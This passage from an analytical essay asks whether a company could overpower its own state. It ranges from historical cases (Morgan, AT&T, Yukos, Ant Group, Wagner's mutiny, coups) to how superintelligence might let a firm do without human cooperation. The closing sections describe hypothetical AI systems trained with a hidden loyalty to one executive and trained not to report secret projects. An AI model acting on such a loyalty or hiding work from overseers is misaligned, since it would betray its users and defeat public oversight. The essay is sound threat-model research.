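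The gold deal gave Morgan little protection when the government challenged one of his companies seven years later. He and the railway owner James J. Hill had put three major railways into a holding company called Northern Securities, and in February 1902 Roosevelt's attorney general announced that the government would sue it. Morgan went to the White House and, by Roosevelt's account, proposed a private settlement, telling him to "send your man to my man and they can fix it up." Roosevelt refused. In March 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the company to dissolve, by five votes to four. Morgan gave $150,000 to Roosevelt's election campaign the same year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Campaign-Finance Scandals?*. Public anger at learning how much of the campaign's money had come from big business led Congress to ban corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907.

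That October, a panic gave Morgan more power over the economy than he had ever had. Depositors rushed to withdraw cash from New York's trust companies, which worked like banks but kept much less cash in reserve. The United States had no central bank to lend to them, so Morgan decided which ones to save. He refused to help the Knickerbocker Trust, which closed on 22 October, and within two days the annual interest rate on overnight loans to stockbrokers reached 100%. Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907* reports that the stock exchange stayed open largely because Morgan collected cash from big companies and had it delivered to the trading floor.

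Morgan also got something in return. US Steel, which he had created, wanted to buy a rival, the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company. US Steel's executives told Roosevelt that the purchase would save a large brokerage that held the rival's shares, and Roosevelt promised not to object. Among the American cases, this is the best example of a businessman using the government's dependence on him to get a favour he might not otherwise have got. William Howard Taft's government sued US Steel in 1911, citing the purchase among other things, but the company won in 1920.

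After the panic, Congress set out to end the government's dependence on Morgan. In 1910 Senator Nelson Aldrich took three bankers, a Treasury official and his own secretary to a private club in Georgia, under cover of a duck hunt. There they drew up the first plan, for a central bank that private banks would largely control. That control caused the plan to stall in the Senate. *The Final Crisis Chronicle* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016) describes how Congress then passed a similar plan with a governing board of presidential appointees, which became the Federal Reserve in December 1913. Bankers kept a role in the new system, but the government no longer depended on one man to stop a panic. In 1914 Congress also restricted companies from sharing directors, a practice through which Morgan's circle had exercised much of its influence.

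### The railways in 1917 and the steel mills in 1952

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, private companies ran nearly all of the country's 250,000 miles of railway. The companies tried to coordinate war traffic themselves, but by December loaded wagons were jamming the lines to the Atlantic ports and cities were short of coal. On 26 December President Woodrow Wilson announced that the government would take control of the railways two days later, under a 1916 law that let the president seize transport in wartime.

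The railway companies did not resist the seizure, and they had little reason to. Wilson promised them their average annual income from the three years before it, and railway shares rose on the news. Congress confirmed the terms in March 1918. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary who ran the railways, later wanted to extend government control for another five years, and the unions wanted to nationalise the railways permanently. Congress instead returned them to their owners in March 1920, by which time the government had lost over $1 billion on them.

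Harry Truman tried something similar in April 1952, during the Korean War, when some 560,000 steelworkers were about to strike for higher pay. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1952), he warned that without steel the country would have to stop making shells and bombs for its soldiers. A few hours before the strike was due, he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills. Little changed inside the mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government, and the firms could keep paying dividends.

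The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The president of Inland Steel answered Truman on national television the next evening, and much of the press sided with the owners. The Saturday Evening Post called the seizure "a flight into pseudo dictatorship", according to the magazine's later article *American Hitler* (2022). A district judge ruled against Truman on 30 April, and the Supreme Court did so on 2 June by six votes to three. Truman returned the mills, and the strike went ahead. It lasted 53 days and ended on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

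The steel companies beat President Truman, but they needed another branch of government to do it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president could not take private property on his own authority to prevent a strike. Congress could have given him that power, but it had rejected a proposal to do so in 1947, so Truman lacked the statutory authority that Wilson had. To get the same protection, a company would need the president to lack clear authority from Congress and to obey the courts.

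### AT&T

AT&T was much larger relative to the US government than any AI company is today. In 1982 its revenue was about $65 billion, equal to nearly 9% of federal spending. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, equals just under 1% of federal spending. AT&T employed about a million people and ran the telephones of most American homes. It had long accepted regulated prices in return for a protected monopoly. The Post Office had also taken over its network as a wartime measure, controlling it from August 1918 to July 1919.

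The government first tried to break up AT&T in 1949, when it sued to separate the company from Western Electric, its equipment maker. AT&T had powerful supporters in the Defense Department, which relied on it for military work, and in 1956 it settled the case and kept Western Electric. Under the settlement, it had to license its patents and stay out of most other businesses, including computers.

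The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974. The company also fought in Congress, where nearly 200 members backed a bill to protect its monopoly, but the bill never passed. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the government to drop the case, arguing that national security required a single telephone network. William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division, refused, and President Ronald Reagan did not overrule him. That September the trial judge, Harold Greene, declined to throw out the case and said the government's evidence pointed to long-standing violations. AT&T settled four months later. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms, but it kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, its research arm. It also won permission to sell computers.

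AT&T's value to the military saved it from a break-up in 1956 but not in 1982, though the Defense Department wanted the company kept whole both times. As with Standard Oil, some of the pieces later merged. One of the seven local companies created by the break-up, by then called SBC, bought its former parent in 2005 and took the AT&T name.

### Yukos and Ant Group

Unlike American companies, Russia's largest private oil company, Yukos, could not expect judges to hear it fairly. By 2003 it was pumping about a fifth of the country's oil. Its chief, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had become Russia's richest man after his bank bought control of the company cheaply from the state in the 1990s. He funded opposition parties, accused officials of corruption on television in front of President Vladimir Putin, and held talks about selling a large stake to an American oil company.

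On 25 October 2003 armed agents boarded Khodorkovsky's plane in Siberia and arrested him for fraud and tax evasion. The authorities then presented his oil company, Yukos, with tax bills that eventually exceeded $25 billion. In December 2004 they auctioned its main production unit to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos had fought in Russian courts, hired foreign lawyers and filed for bankruptcy in Texas, where a judge issued an order to stop the sale, but Russia went ahead with it. Russia liquidated the company in November 2007 and held Khodorkovsky in prison for ten years in all.

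The tax claims had some basis, since Yukos had routed sales through shell companies in low-tax regions. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found parts of the enforcement unfair but did not find proof of a political motive. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague went further. It concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion. Russia has refused to pay, and the owners lost everything within reach of its police.

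China moved faster against Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay. Ant had about a billion users and handled some $17 trillion of payments in the year to June 2020. It was about to sell shares worth at least $34 billion, which would have been a world record. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, told an audience of senior officials in Shanghai that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality and that its regulators were stifling innovation. On 2 November the regulators summoned him, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange halted the sale.

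Ant did not sue or campaign. At the meeting with regulators, Ma offered to hand over any of Ant's platforms that the country needed, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. He then stayed out of public view for almost three months. Ant restructured under the central bank's supervision, Ma gave up control in January 2023, and that July the company paid a fine of nearly $1 billion. A share buyback then valued Ant at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. Ma remains a billionaire. Alibaba, the online retailer he also founded, paid a record fine in 2021 but is still one of China's largest companies.

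### Force and speed

Some of these industries had private forces, which they used against workers. In 1892 Andrew Carnegie's steel company sent about 300 armed guards from the Pinkerton detective agency to its mill at Homestead, Pennsylvania, where they fought a gun battle with locked-out workers and surrendered. The state then sent 8,500 militiamen, who took back the mill for the company. Pennsylvania also licensed private police for coal and iron companies until the 1930s. This kind of violence depended on the government's permission or support, and none of these companies turned it on the government. Their restraint came from more than respect for the law, since Standard Oil had evaded Ohio's order for years.

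The time that governments took varied from a few hours to 19 years.

| Target | What the government did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Securities | Antitrust suit | 2 years from announcement to ruling |
| Standard Oil | Antitrust suit | 4½ years from suit to final ruling, or 19 from Ohio's first ruling |
| Morgan's role in panics | New central bank | 6 years from panic to law |
| Railways | Seizure under a wartime law | 2 days from announcement to control |
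| Steel mills | Seizure without a law | Hours to seize, 55 days to lose in court |
| AT&T | Antitrust suit | 9 years from suit to break-up |
| Yukos | Arrest, tax claims and forced sale | 14 months to lose its main unit, 4 years to liquidation |
| Ant Group | Regulators' orders | 10 days from speech to halted sale, 2¾ years to final fine |

Strong courts slow a government down, but less than the antitrust cases suggest. Wilson took the railways faster than China stopped Ant's share sale, because Congress had passed the necessary law 16 months earlier. Antitrust suits take years because the government must first prove that the company broke the law, while the company keeps operating and growing. Such delays were tolerable with oil and telephones, which changed slowly, but nine years is far too long if a company's power could double several times during the trial.

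### Did multinationals outgrow the state?

While the American government was coming to accept AT&T, many economists thought that companies in general were about to escape government control. By the late 1960s American firms had factories all over the world. The economist Charles Kindleberger wrote in 1969 that the nation state was just about finished as an economic unit. Two years later the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon published *Sovereignty at Bay*, which opened by saying that sovereign states were suddenly feeling naked. The title became shorthand for the belief that multinationals would outgrow states.

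Vernon's argument was narrower than his title, and in 1981 he complained that people had confused the two. He did not expect states to wither. He thought governments wanted the jobs and technology that multinationals brought but resented losing control, because each government could regulate only the part of a company within its borders. He also stressed that an American firm's foreign factories answered to two governments at once. In 1982, for example, Washington forbade the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American engineering firm, to ship equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and France ordered it to ship. The subsidiary obeyed France, and Washington cut it off from American exports until the dispute ended.

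Vernon also explained why a company's bargaining power can shrink after it invests, an idea now known as the obsolescing bargain. Before an oil company drills, the host government needs its money and skill. Once the wells are pumping, the company can't move them, and the government can demand a larger share or the whole business. This happened on a large scale within a few years of the book. Saudi Arabia bought out the four American owners of its oil industry between 1973 and 1980. Three of them, later known as Exxon, Mobil and Chevron, were descendants of Standard Oil.

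Jagannathan (2026) revives the stronger prediction for technology companies, arguing in *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance* that corporate power may now equal or exceed state power. He counts only two major American break-ups in more than a century, in 1911 and 1984, and notes that Microsoft escaped a third. He doubts that Washington or Beijing will curb their own technology giants, because a state's power may now depend on the technology these companies create. He thinks each government is more likely to work with its own giants against those from other countries. That is a good reason to expect few break-ups, but it concerns whether governments will choose to break companies up, rather than whether they can. In his own example, China disciplined Alibaba and then allowed it to prosper, though it could have gone further.

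## Why has money not been enough to seize a state?

A technology billionaire would gain little by buying the loyalty of the deputy marshals who enforce court orders against companies, because the government could send other people if the marshals refused to act. This is true even though the United States has only about 4,000 deputy marshals, and doubling all their salaries would cost well under $1 billion a year.

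In September 1957 Orval Faubus, the governor of Arkansas, defied a federal court by using the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers and took command of the entire Arkansas National Guard, about 10,000 men. That autumn the same Guard helped protect the students on their way to class. The guardsmen changed sides on orders from higher up, without being paid to, and each man could assume that the others would obey. The state's monopoly on force depends on that assumption. The state usually doesn't have to fight, because people who expect to lose tend to give in first.

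### How states gathered the weapons

European rulers did not always have this advantage. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the American sociologist Charles Tilly traced how they got it. In the late Middle Ages, nobles had castles and armed followers, towns had militias, and merchant ships carried guns. To win wars, kings needed taxes, and to collect taxes they needed officials and soldiers at home. So they tore down castles, banned private armies and made it harder for civilians to keep weapons, until royal forces were far stronger than anyone else's in the country.

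In an earlier essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Tilly compared states to protection rackets. A state fights rivals abroad, crushes rivals at home, protects its supporters and takes money from the population to pay for this. Each activity helps the others. A king who has disarmed his nobles can tax their lands, and the taxes pay for the army that keeps them disarmed.

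Money could buy armies in this period, and Tilly gives it a large role. Rich trading cities such as Venice hired soldiers by contract. In Florence, the banker Cosimo de' Medici dominated the government for 30 years from 1434, mostly by getting his friends into elected posts. When opponents threatened his control in 1458, troops from Milan helped him keep it. The Medici bank is probably the best historical example of a business whose owner took over his home state, although that state was a city of about 40,000 people.

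Hiring an army is risky because a commander strong enough to seize a state for an employer is also strong enough to keep it. Milan's republic hired Cosimo's ally Francesco Sforza to defend it. He turned on the city, starved it into surrender and became its duke in 1450.

The market for hired armies shrank around the time of the French Revolution, when states began to recruit forces from their own citizens that were too large for any banker to match. A rich company today can still hire many guards. Allied Universal, an American security firm, employs roughly 800,000 people, which is more than most countries have in their armies. But they are spread over thousands of clients' offices, shops and airports, most have no heavier weapon than a pistol, and they signed up to guard buildings, not to fight.

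### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

A company without an army could try to win over the state's own soldiers. A coup is an illegal seizure of the government by a small group, usually from within the state. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why some coups succeed. He rejected both the idea that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, and the idea that the more popular side wins, as in an election. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), they felt bound by self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers to pick the likely winner.

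Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", a definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Plotters seize the radio station to announce that they have already won, because the claim becomes true if enough officers believe it. The theory also explains why most coups involve little bloodshed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that Singh's interviewees did not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or shoot at fellow soldiers.

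A small minority of an army can carry out a coup. In the AXRP episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gives the example of a tenth of the army storming the main buildings and silencing the key commanders. The other soldiers may all prefer the old government, but they can't safely ask one another whether they do.

Bribes are less useful here than they seem, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an officer loses 3 points if he stays loyal and the coup succeeds, because the new rulers dismiss him, and 9 points if he joins and it fails, because he goes to prison or worse. Joining is then the better bet only if he thinks the coup has more than a 75% chance of success.

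Suppose a billionaire now offers him money. Cash in advance doesn't give him a reason to join, since he can take it and stay loyal, or report the offer. He gets a reward promised for after victory only if the coup wins. A reward worth 3 points would persuade him to join if he thought the coup had a 60% chance of winning, instead of 75%. If he thought it had only a 25% chance, the reward would have to be worth 24 points. Money is therefore most persuasive when the plotters already look likely to win, and a company with no soldiers doesn't look likely to win.

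In AD 193 a rich Roman senator, Didius Julianus, bought the throne. The emperor's bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard, had murdered the emperor Pertinax and invited bids to replace him. Julianus won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. But the frontier legions had taken no part in the sale, and one of their commanders, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome. The guard abandoned Julianus, the Senate condemned him to death, and a soldier killed him 66 days after he became emperor.

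Singh probably goes too far in dismissing ideology. Orbach notes that seven of the eight coup attempts Singh studied closely took place in Ghana, and that Singh's data begin in 1950. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and for some hours undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Their support collapsed after Emperor Hirohito, whose authority even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the rising down. In Germany in July 1944, officers began to desert the plot against Hitler once they heard on the radio that he was alive.

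Turkey's failed coup of 2016 poses another problem for Singh's coordination theory, since the plotters captured a television station and still lost. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Aslan (2020) nonetheless finds in *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* that this coup and three earlier Turkish ones fit the theory well.

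These objections make it harder for a company to seize a state, because soldiers' beliefs about who has the right to rule affect what they expect other soldiers to do. Each Japanese officer knew that the others revered the emperor. Davidson describes American troops as strongly loyal to the Constitution, and an American officer who hears that the president has given an order can be fairly sure that other units will follow it. If the same officer heard that the chief executive of an AI company had taken charge of the country, he would have no reason to expect anyone else to obey.

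### What the coup figures count

About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. By October 2024 the same dataset contained 491 attempts and 245 successes, according to *Coups and regimes*. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which starts in 1945 and uses a wider definition, listed 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies by early 2026.

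A company's chances would be much worse than even, because Powell and Thyne's success rate covers only attempts by soldiers and other members of the state elite. They excluded 18 events on other researchers' lists because foreign governments or mercenaries were behind them. Capozza also argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until the odds justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects their appetite for risk more than how easy governments are to topple.

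Coups are also rare in the kind of country where AI companies are based. Only 12 of the 457 attempts took place in Europe, and four of those succeeded. Of 29 attempts from 2010 onwards, 22 were in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' development ranking, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* finds that the best predictor of a coup is how much influence the army already has over the government. China's army has a lot of political influence, but it answers to the ruling party.

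Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher rank, and later researchers have confirmed this with newer data. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) separates officers who already belong to the political elite, such as chiefs of staff and defence ministers, from all other officers. The elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and the others in 29%. *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (Eschenauer-Engler, 2023) presents data, collected with Bastian Herre, that group coup attempts by the rank of the officers. Junior and middle-ranking officers succeeded in about 36% of their attempts, and senior officers did best.

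In that dataset, civilians led only 35 of the 452 coup attempts whose leaders are known. They succeeded about half the time, but they were members of the government and still needed the army. When Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962, he failed because too few soldiers backed him.

Davidson describes a trick from Singh's book that only insiders can use. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Each commander sees that nobody objects and concludes that the others are on board. A chief executive can't call that meeting, so a company would need a general to do it. Once the coup had succeeded, the general would have the soldiers, and the company couldn't force the general to keep their deal.

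### What holds a company back

A company needs thousands of people to go along with a takeover, and any of them can refuse or inform the police. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the trains and the power supply. Kapp gave up after four days, although no army had attacked him.

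A company's own staff may be less of an obstacle than Germany's civil servants were. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within five days. Defending a popular boss and the value of their shares is very different from attacking their government, but the employees did side with Altman against the board that was legally in charge of the company.

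Building a private army takes years, and people notice. Recruits have to train somewhere, and heavy weapons come from a small number of manufacturers whose main customers are governments. The law usually forbids it too. In 1879 Illinois banned private militias from drilling or parading with arms without the governor's permission. Herman Presser then led about 400 armed men through Chicago, and the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1886. The fine was only $10, but the ruling let states stop such groups long before they were strong enough to fight the army. The evidence is limited mainly because hardly any company in a strong state has tried to build an army.

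The company's property depends on the law it would be breaking. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain froze the assets of Roman Abramovich, the Russian billionaire who owned Chelsea Football Club, although no court had convicted him of anything. The club could not sell new tickets, and by the end of May he had sold it for £2.5 billion, which went into a frozen account. The owners of Yukos, a Russian oil company, lost even more. Governments can freeze shares and bank deposits within hours because these are only entries in records that other people keep. Buildings and machines are somewhat safer, if the company can defend them and keep them running.

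Rival firms and rich individuals have reasons to side with the state. They gain if it weakens a dominant company, and a company that could seize the government could also seize their businesses. British merchants pressed for an end to the East India Company's monopoly. In the 1990s Netscape, which made a competing web browser, gave the US Justice Department material for its antitrust case against Microsoft. But these rivals were helping a government that was in no danger. In a real crisis they might wait to see who was winning, as Singh's officers did.

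Lobbying is also far cheaper than revolution. What tech firms spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 would cover about 20 minutes of US defence spending. Lobbying is less risky too, because a company that loses a vote can try again next year, and Rockefeller became richer after losing his antitrust case. But these advantages only give a company a reason not to fight, and that reason disappears once its leaders expect to lose everything anyway.

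The need for cooperation has the best evidence, which comes from hundreds of coups. People such as Kapp failed without it even though they already had troops in the capital. Companies may so rarely have tried to overthrow their own governments because lobbying is cheap, but this is hard to prove, since executives who never consider a coup leave no record of their reasons. The explanation that rivals rally to the state has the weakest evidence.

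### Wagner's mutiny

The Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, had an army inside its home state. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had become rich by catering for the Kremlin, built up the group from 2014. It fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. By American estimates, it had about 50,000 men in Ukraine in early 2023, most of them convicts recruited from Russian prisons.

In June 2023 Russia's defence ministry ordered all such groups to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. He had publicly insulted the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, for months, but President Vladimir Putin backed the ministry. On 23 June, after his lobbying had failed, Prigozhin accused the army of bombing his camps and announced a "march for justice".

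Overnight his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, a city of over a million people, almost without a fight. An armoured column then drove north and, by Prigozhin's account, got within 200 km of Moscow. Wagner shot down several military aircraft on the way and killed about a dozen airmen. Most of the soldiers and police along the route neither fought nor joined the column, as Singh would expect of people who don't yet know who will win.

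The signals that came all favoured the government. Putin went on television and called the mutiny treason. General Sergei Surovikin, whom Prigozhin had often praised, released a video telling the fighters to return to their bases. Regional governors declared their loyalty to Putin, and no large army unit changed sides. On the evening of 24 June Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus and turned his men back.

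Prigozhin said he had wanted to remove Shoigu and the army's chief of staff and had no plan to overthrow Putin. Within days of the mutiny, his media company closed and the state began taking over his contracts and fighters. He died on 23 August when his plane crashed north-west of Moscow. Western officials suspected that the Kremlin had ordered his death, but the Kremlin denied it.

For most of a day the Russian state could not stop Wagner, Yevgeny Prigozhin's private military company, from driving tanks towards Moscow. This is the best evidence that a government's monopoly on force can be weaker than it looks. But Prigozhin had not had to build his army in secret, because the state had helped him build it. Putin said afterwards that the state had paid Wagner's fighters 86 billion roubles, or about $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. The defence ministry supplied much of Wagner's heavy equipment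 and ammunition. Even with this help, Prigozhin needed Russian soldiers to join him, and they didn't.

### The alleged Business Plot

The alleged Business Plot of 1933 became public because the man chosen to lead it talked. Otherwise, the conspirators would probably have left us nothing to study.

Smedley Butler, a retired US Marine general, told a House committee in November 1934 that a bond salesman named Gerald MacGuire had been courting him since the summer of 1933. MacGuire first wanted him to speak to a veterans' convention in favour of the gold standard, which President Franklin Roosevelt had just abandoned. A year later, Butler said, MacGuire asked him to lead 500,000 veterans to Washington. Roosevelt would stay on as a figurehead while a new "secretary of general affairs" ran the government. MacGuire supposedly had $3 million and could get $300 million more.

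Some of this is well established. MacGuire did approach Butler, and he handled large sums from Robert Sterling Clark, an heir to the Singer sewing machine fortune. He travelled around Europe and wrote home about veterans' movements there. The journalist Paul Comly French testified that MacGuire had described a similar scheme to him. MacGuire denied it under oath, but the committee did not believe him. Its report of February 1935 concluded that people had discussed and planned a fascist organisation and might have acted when their backers thought the time was right.

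Nobody has established that a group of leading businessmen agreed to the plan, or that the $300 million existed. The committee did not question most of the prominent men whose names came up, and prosecutors charged no one. There is no evidence of weapons, units or serving officers. MacGuire may have exaggerated to Butler, or to Clark, whose money he was spending. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. thought MacGuire probably had some wild scheme in mind but that the republic was in little danger.

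Even by Butler's account, the plotters had money but no soldiers, so they needed a man whom veterans would follow. Butler was a poor choice because he had campaigned for Roosevelt in 1932, and he informed on them. The case fits the claim that cooperation is the hardest thing to buy, but it is weak evidence. Plots become known mostly when somebody talks, so looking only at known plots overstates how reliably people inform.

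### The cases compared

| Company and target | Own armed force | Home-state backing | Strength of target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, Mughal empire, 1686–90 | Small | Yes | Strong | Defeat |
| East India Company, Bengal, 1757–65 | Thousands of troops | Yes | Divided | Conquest |
| East India Company, Britain, 1773–1858 | Huge, but in India | Target was the home state | Strong | Absorbed by the state |
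| British South Africa Company, Ndebele, 1893 | Hundreds, with machine guns | Yes | Poorly armed | Conquest |
| British South Africa Company, Transvaal, 1895–96 | About 500 | Publicly disowned | Small but well armed | Surrender |
| Zemurray, Honduras, 1911 | Hired band | No, but little resistance | Weak | President replaced |
| United Fruit, Guatemala, 1954 | None | US government ran the coup | Weak beside the US | President overthrown |
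| Union Minière, Congo, 1960–63 | Funded Katanga's force | Belgian, then fading | Very weak, with UN help | Secession failed |
| Standard Oil and AT&T, United States | None | Target was the home state | Strong | Broken up |
| Yukos, Russia, 2003–07 | None | Target was the home state | Strong | Liquidated |
| Ant Group, China, 2020–23 | None | Target was the home state | Strong | Restructured |
| Wagner, Russia, 2023 | Thousands, with tanks | Paid for by the state it defied | Strong but hesitant | Stood down in a day |

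No company in the table beat a strong state, and none overthrew its own. But these are a dozen well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't settle what is possible. In all of them, companies and governments alike needed people to fight, keep the accounts and run the trains. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects that capable AI and robots would break the link between a country's military power and its population size. The record is a good guide to what a company can do while it needs those people, but it would be a much weaker guide if machines could replace them.

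## What would superintelligence change?

Wolfgang Kapp's troops held Berlin in March 1920, but his coup failed because officials refused to work for him and strikers stopped the trains. A company with superintelligence would need far fewer people. AI could do its programming, planning and engineering, and if the AI obeyed the chief executive, it would not refuse orders or report them to the police as human employees might. But the company would still need chips, electricity and buildings, and all of these would at first be subject to the laws of its home country.

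### Workers who don't refuse

A leader who needs the help of 10,000 people has to keep them willing to give it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI workers loyal to one person would remove this need. They imagine an AI company that builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers say this would slow the work. Nobody needs to be planning a coup at this point. The chief executive can later ask the system to give the next model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. A human engineer might have refused this request or told a journalist about it.

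Obedient machines would also avoid the coordination problem that decides many coups. Copies of an AI that obeys one person would have no reason to wait to see which side the others join, and they wouldn't need bribes.

However, a company can replace only its own staff. Police officers, soldiers and central bankers will stay human until their own employers replace them. *AI-enabled coups* accepts that AI with open or secret loyalties is a danger mainly once governments and armies have given AI important jobs, and it expects strong pressure to make AI in those jobs follow the law. The AI company itself will therefore probably be the first place where willing people are no longer needed, and it is also where outsiders see least. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped get Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. Such a threat would have little effect if AI were already doing their work.

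### Secrecy and speed

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. A few of them passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, though the American public learned almost nothing about it until the bombing of Hiroshima. A weapons project staffed by a dozen people and millions of AI copies would have only a dozen people who could leak its secrets. The AI might also report the project if its makers had trained it to alert outsiders when asked to do such work, as *AI-enabled coups* recommends, but a chief executive who wanted secrecy would train it not to.

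A superintelligence could also think much faster than people. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and works 24 hours a day instead of eight could do a year of a person's planning in about 12 days. But prototypes would still take as long to test, and concrete would still take as long to set. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city.

### Copies that trust each other

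In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why one giant firm doesn't do everything. As a firm grows, each extra activity becomes harder to manage, until buying from an outsider is cheaper. The East India Company grew so hard to manage that its governors fought wars London had forbidden.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, suggested in a comment on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* that AI could remove this limit on size. Copies of one AI can probably coordinate much better than different people or AIs from different companies can. Each new copy would then be worth more to a company that already had many, which would make a single dominant company more likely. A reply pointed out that this holds whether the copies obey orders or share values, so research that makes AI more reliable would also make copies better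 at working together.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running an organisation of millions of AI copies. Identical copies also share the same blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool them all, whereas somebody in a human organisation might notice it.

### How many workers could one company run?

According to *AI-enabled coups*, an AI company could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers by 2030. This 10,000-fold range comes entirely from uncertainty about how much computing power is needed to match a human brain.

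The calculation divides the company's computing power by the amount one AI worker needs. The report assumes that AI will be as efficient as the brain, which it estimates performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second. Both ends of that range imply the same total for the company, about 10²³ operations per second. The calculation then multiplies the result by five, because an AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year and the average American works about 1,800. The first row of the table uses a less favourable assumption than the report's.

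| Operations per second for one AI worker | Copies the company could run | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ (100 times worse than the report's worst case) | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who surveyed the evidence on the brain in 2020, thought 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. But evolution had a long time to make brains efficient, and the first AI that can do everything an expert can may be less efficient. In that case the company would get a workforce the size of a large firm's instead of a country's. The figure of 50 million geniuses in Amodei's essay is near the bottom of the report's range.

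The total of 10²³ is also generous. It equals the output of about 100 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip in 2023, running at full speed. They would draw some 70 gigawatts before cooling, roughly a seventh of average US electricity use. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A company that sells AI also can't use every chip for its own plans without cutting off its customers, and they would notice.

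Even the lower figure, 5 million tireless experts, would equal a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work full-time in research and development worldwide, all controlled by one company. The report's claim that such a company could put far more labour into weapons research or hacking than the whole world does today is well supported for the middle of the range, but less so for the bottom. These figures don't measure how much the extra workers would achieve. Adding engineers does little to speed up a project if they all have to wait for the same test result.

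### How a small lead could grow

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares AI to cars in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The police needed cars once criminals had them, and she argues that everyone else will likewise need AI for defence once attackers use it. AI already finds so many flaws in important software that developers rely on it to fix them fast enough. Auditors, police forces and armies may also come to depend on it.

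A government can tolerate this dependence while several companies sell similar AI, because it can switch suppliers or use one company's system to check another's. Cotra worries that an intelligence explosion would remove these options. If one company is a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as people at AI research, it could soon have systems far better than anyone else's. The public might then have to "rely entirely on Claude" for protection from Claude.

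Suppose the leader is three months ahead when AI makes its research ten times faster. In the three months its rivals need to reach the same point at the old pace, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months before. If the rivals then speed up tenfold too, they stay 30 months of old-pace progress behind, although the calendar gap is still three months. If AI only doubles the speed of research, the gap grows to six months of old-pace progress.

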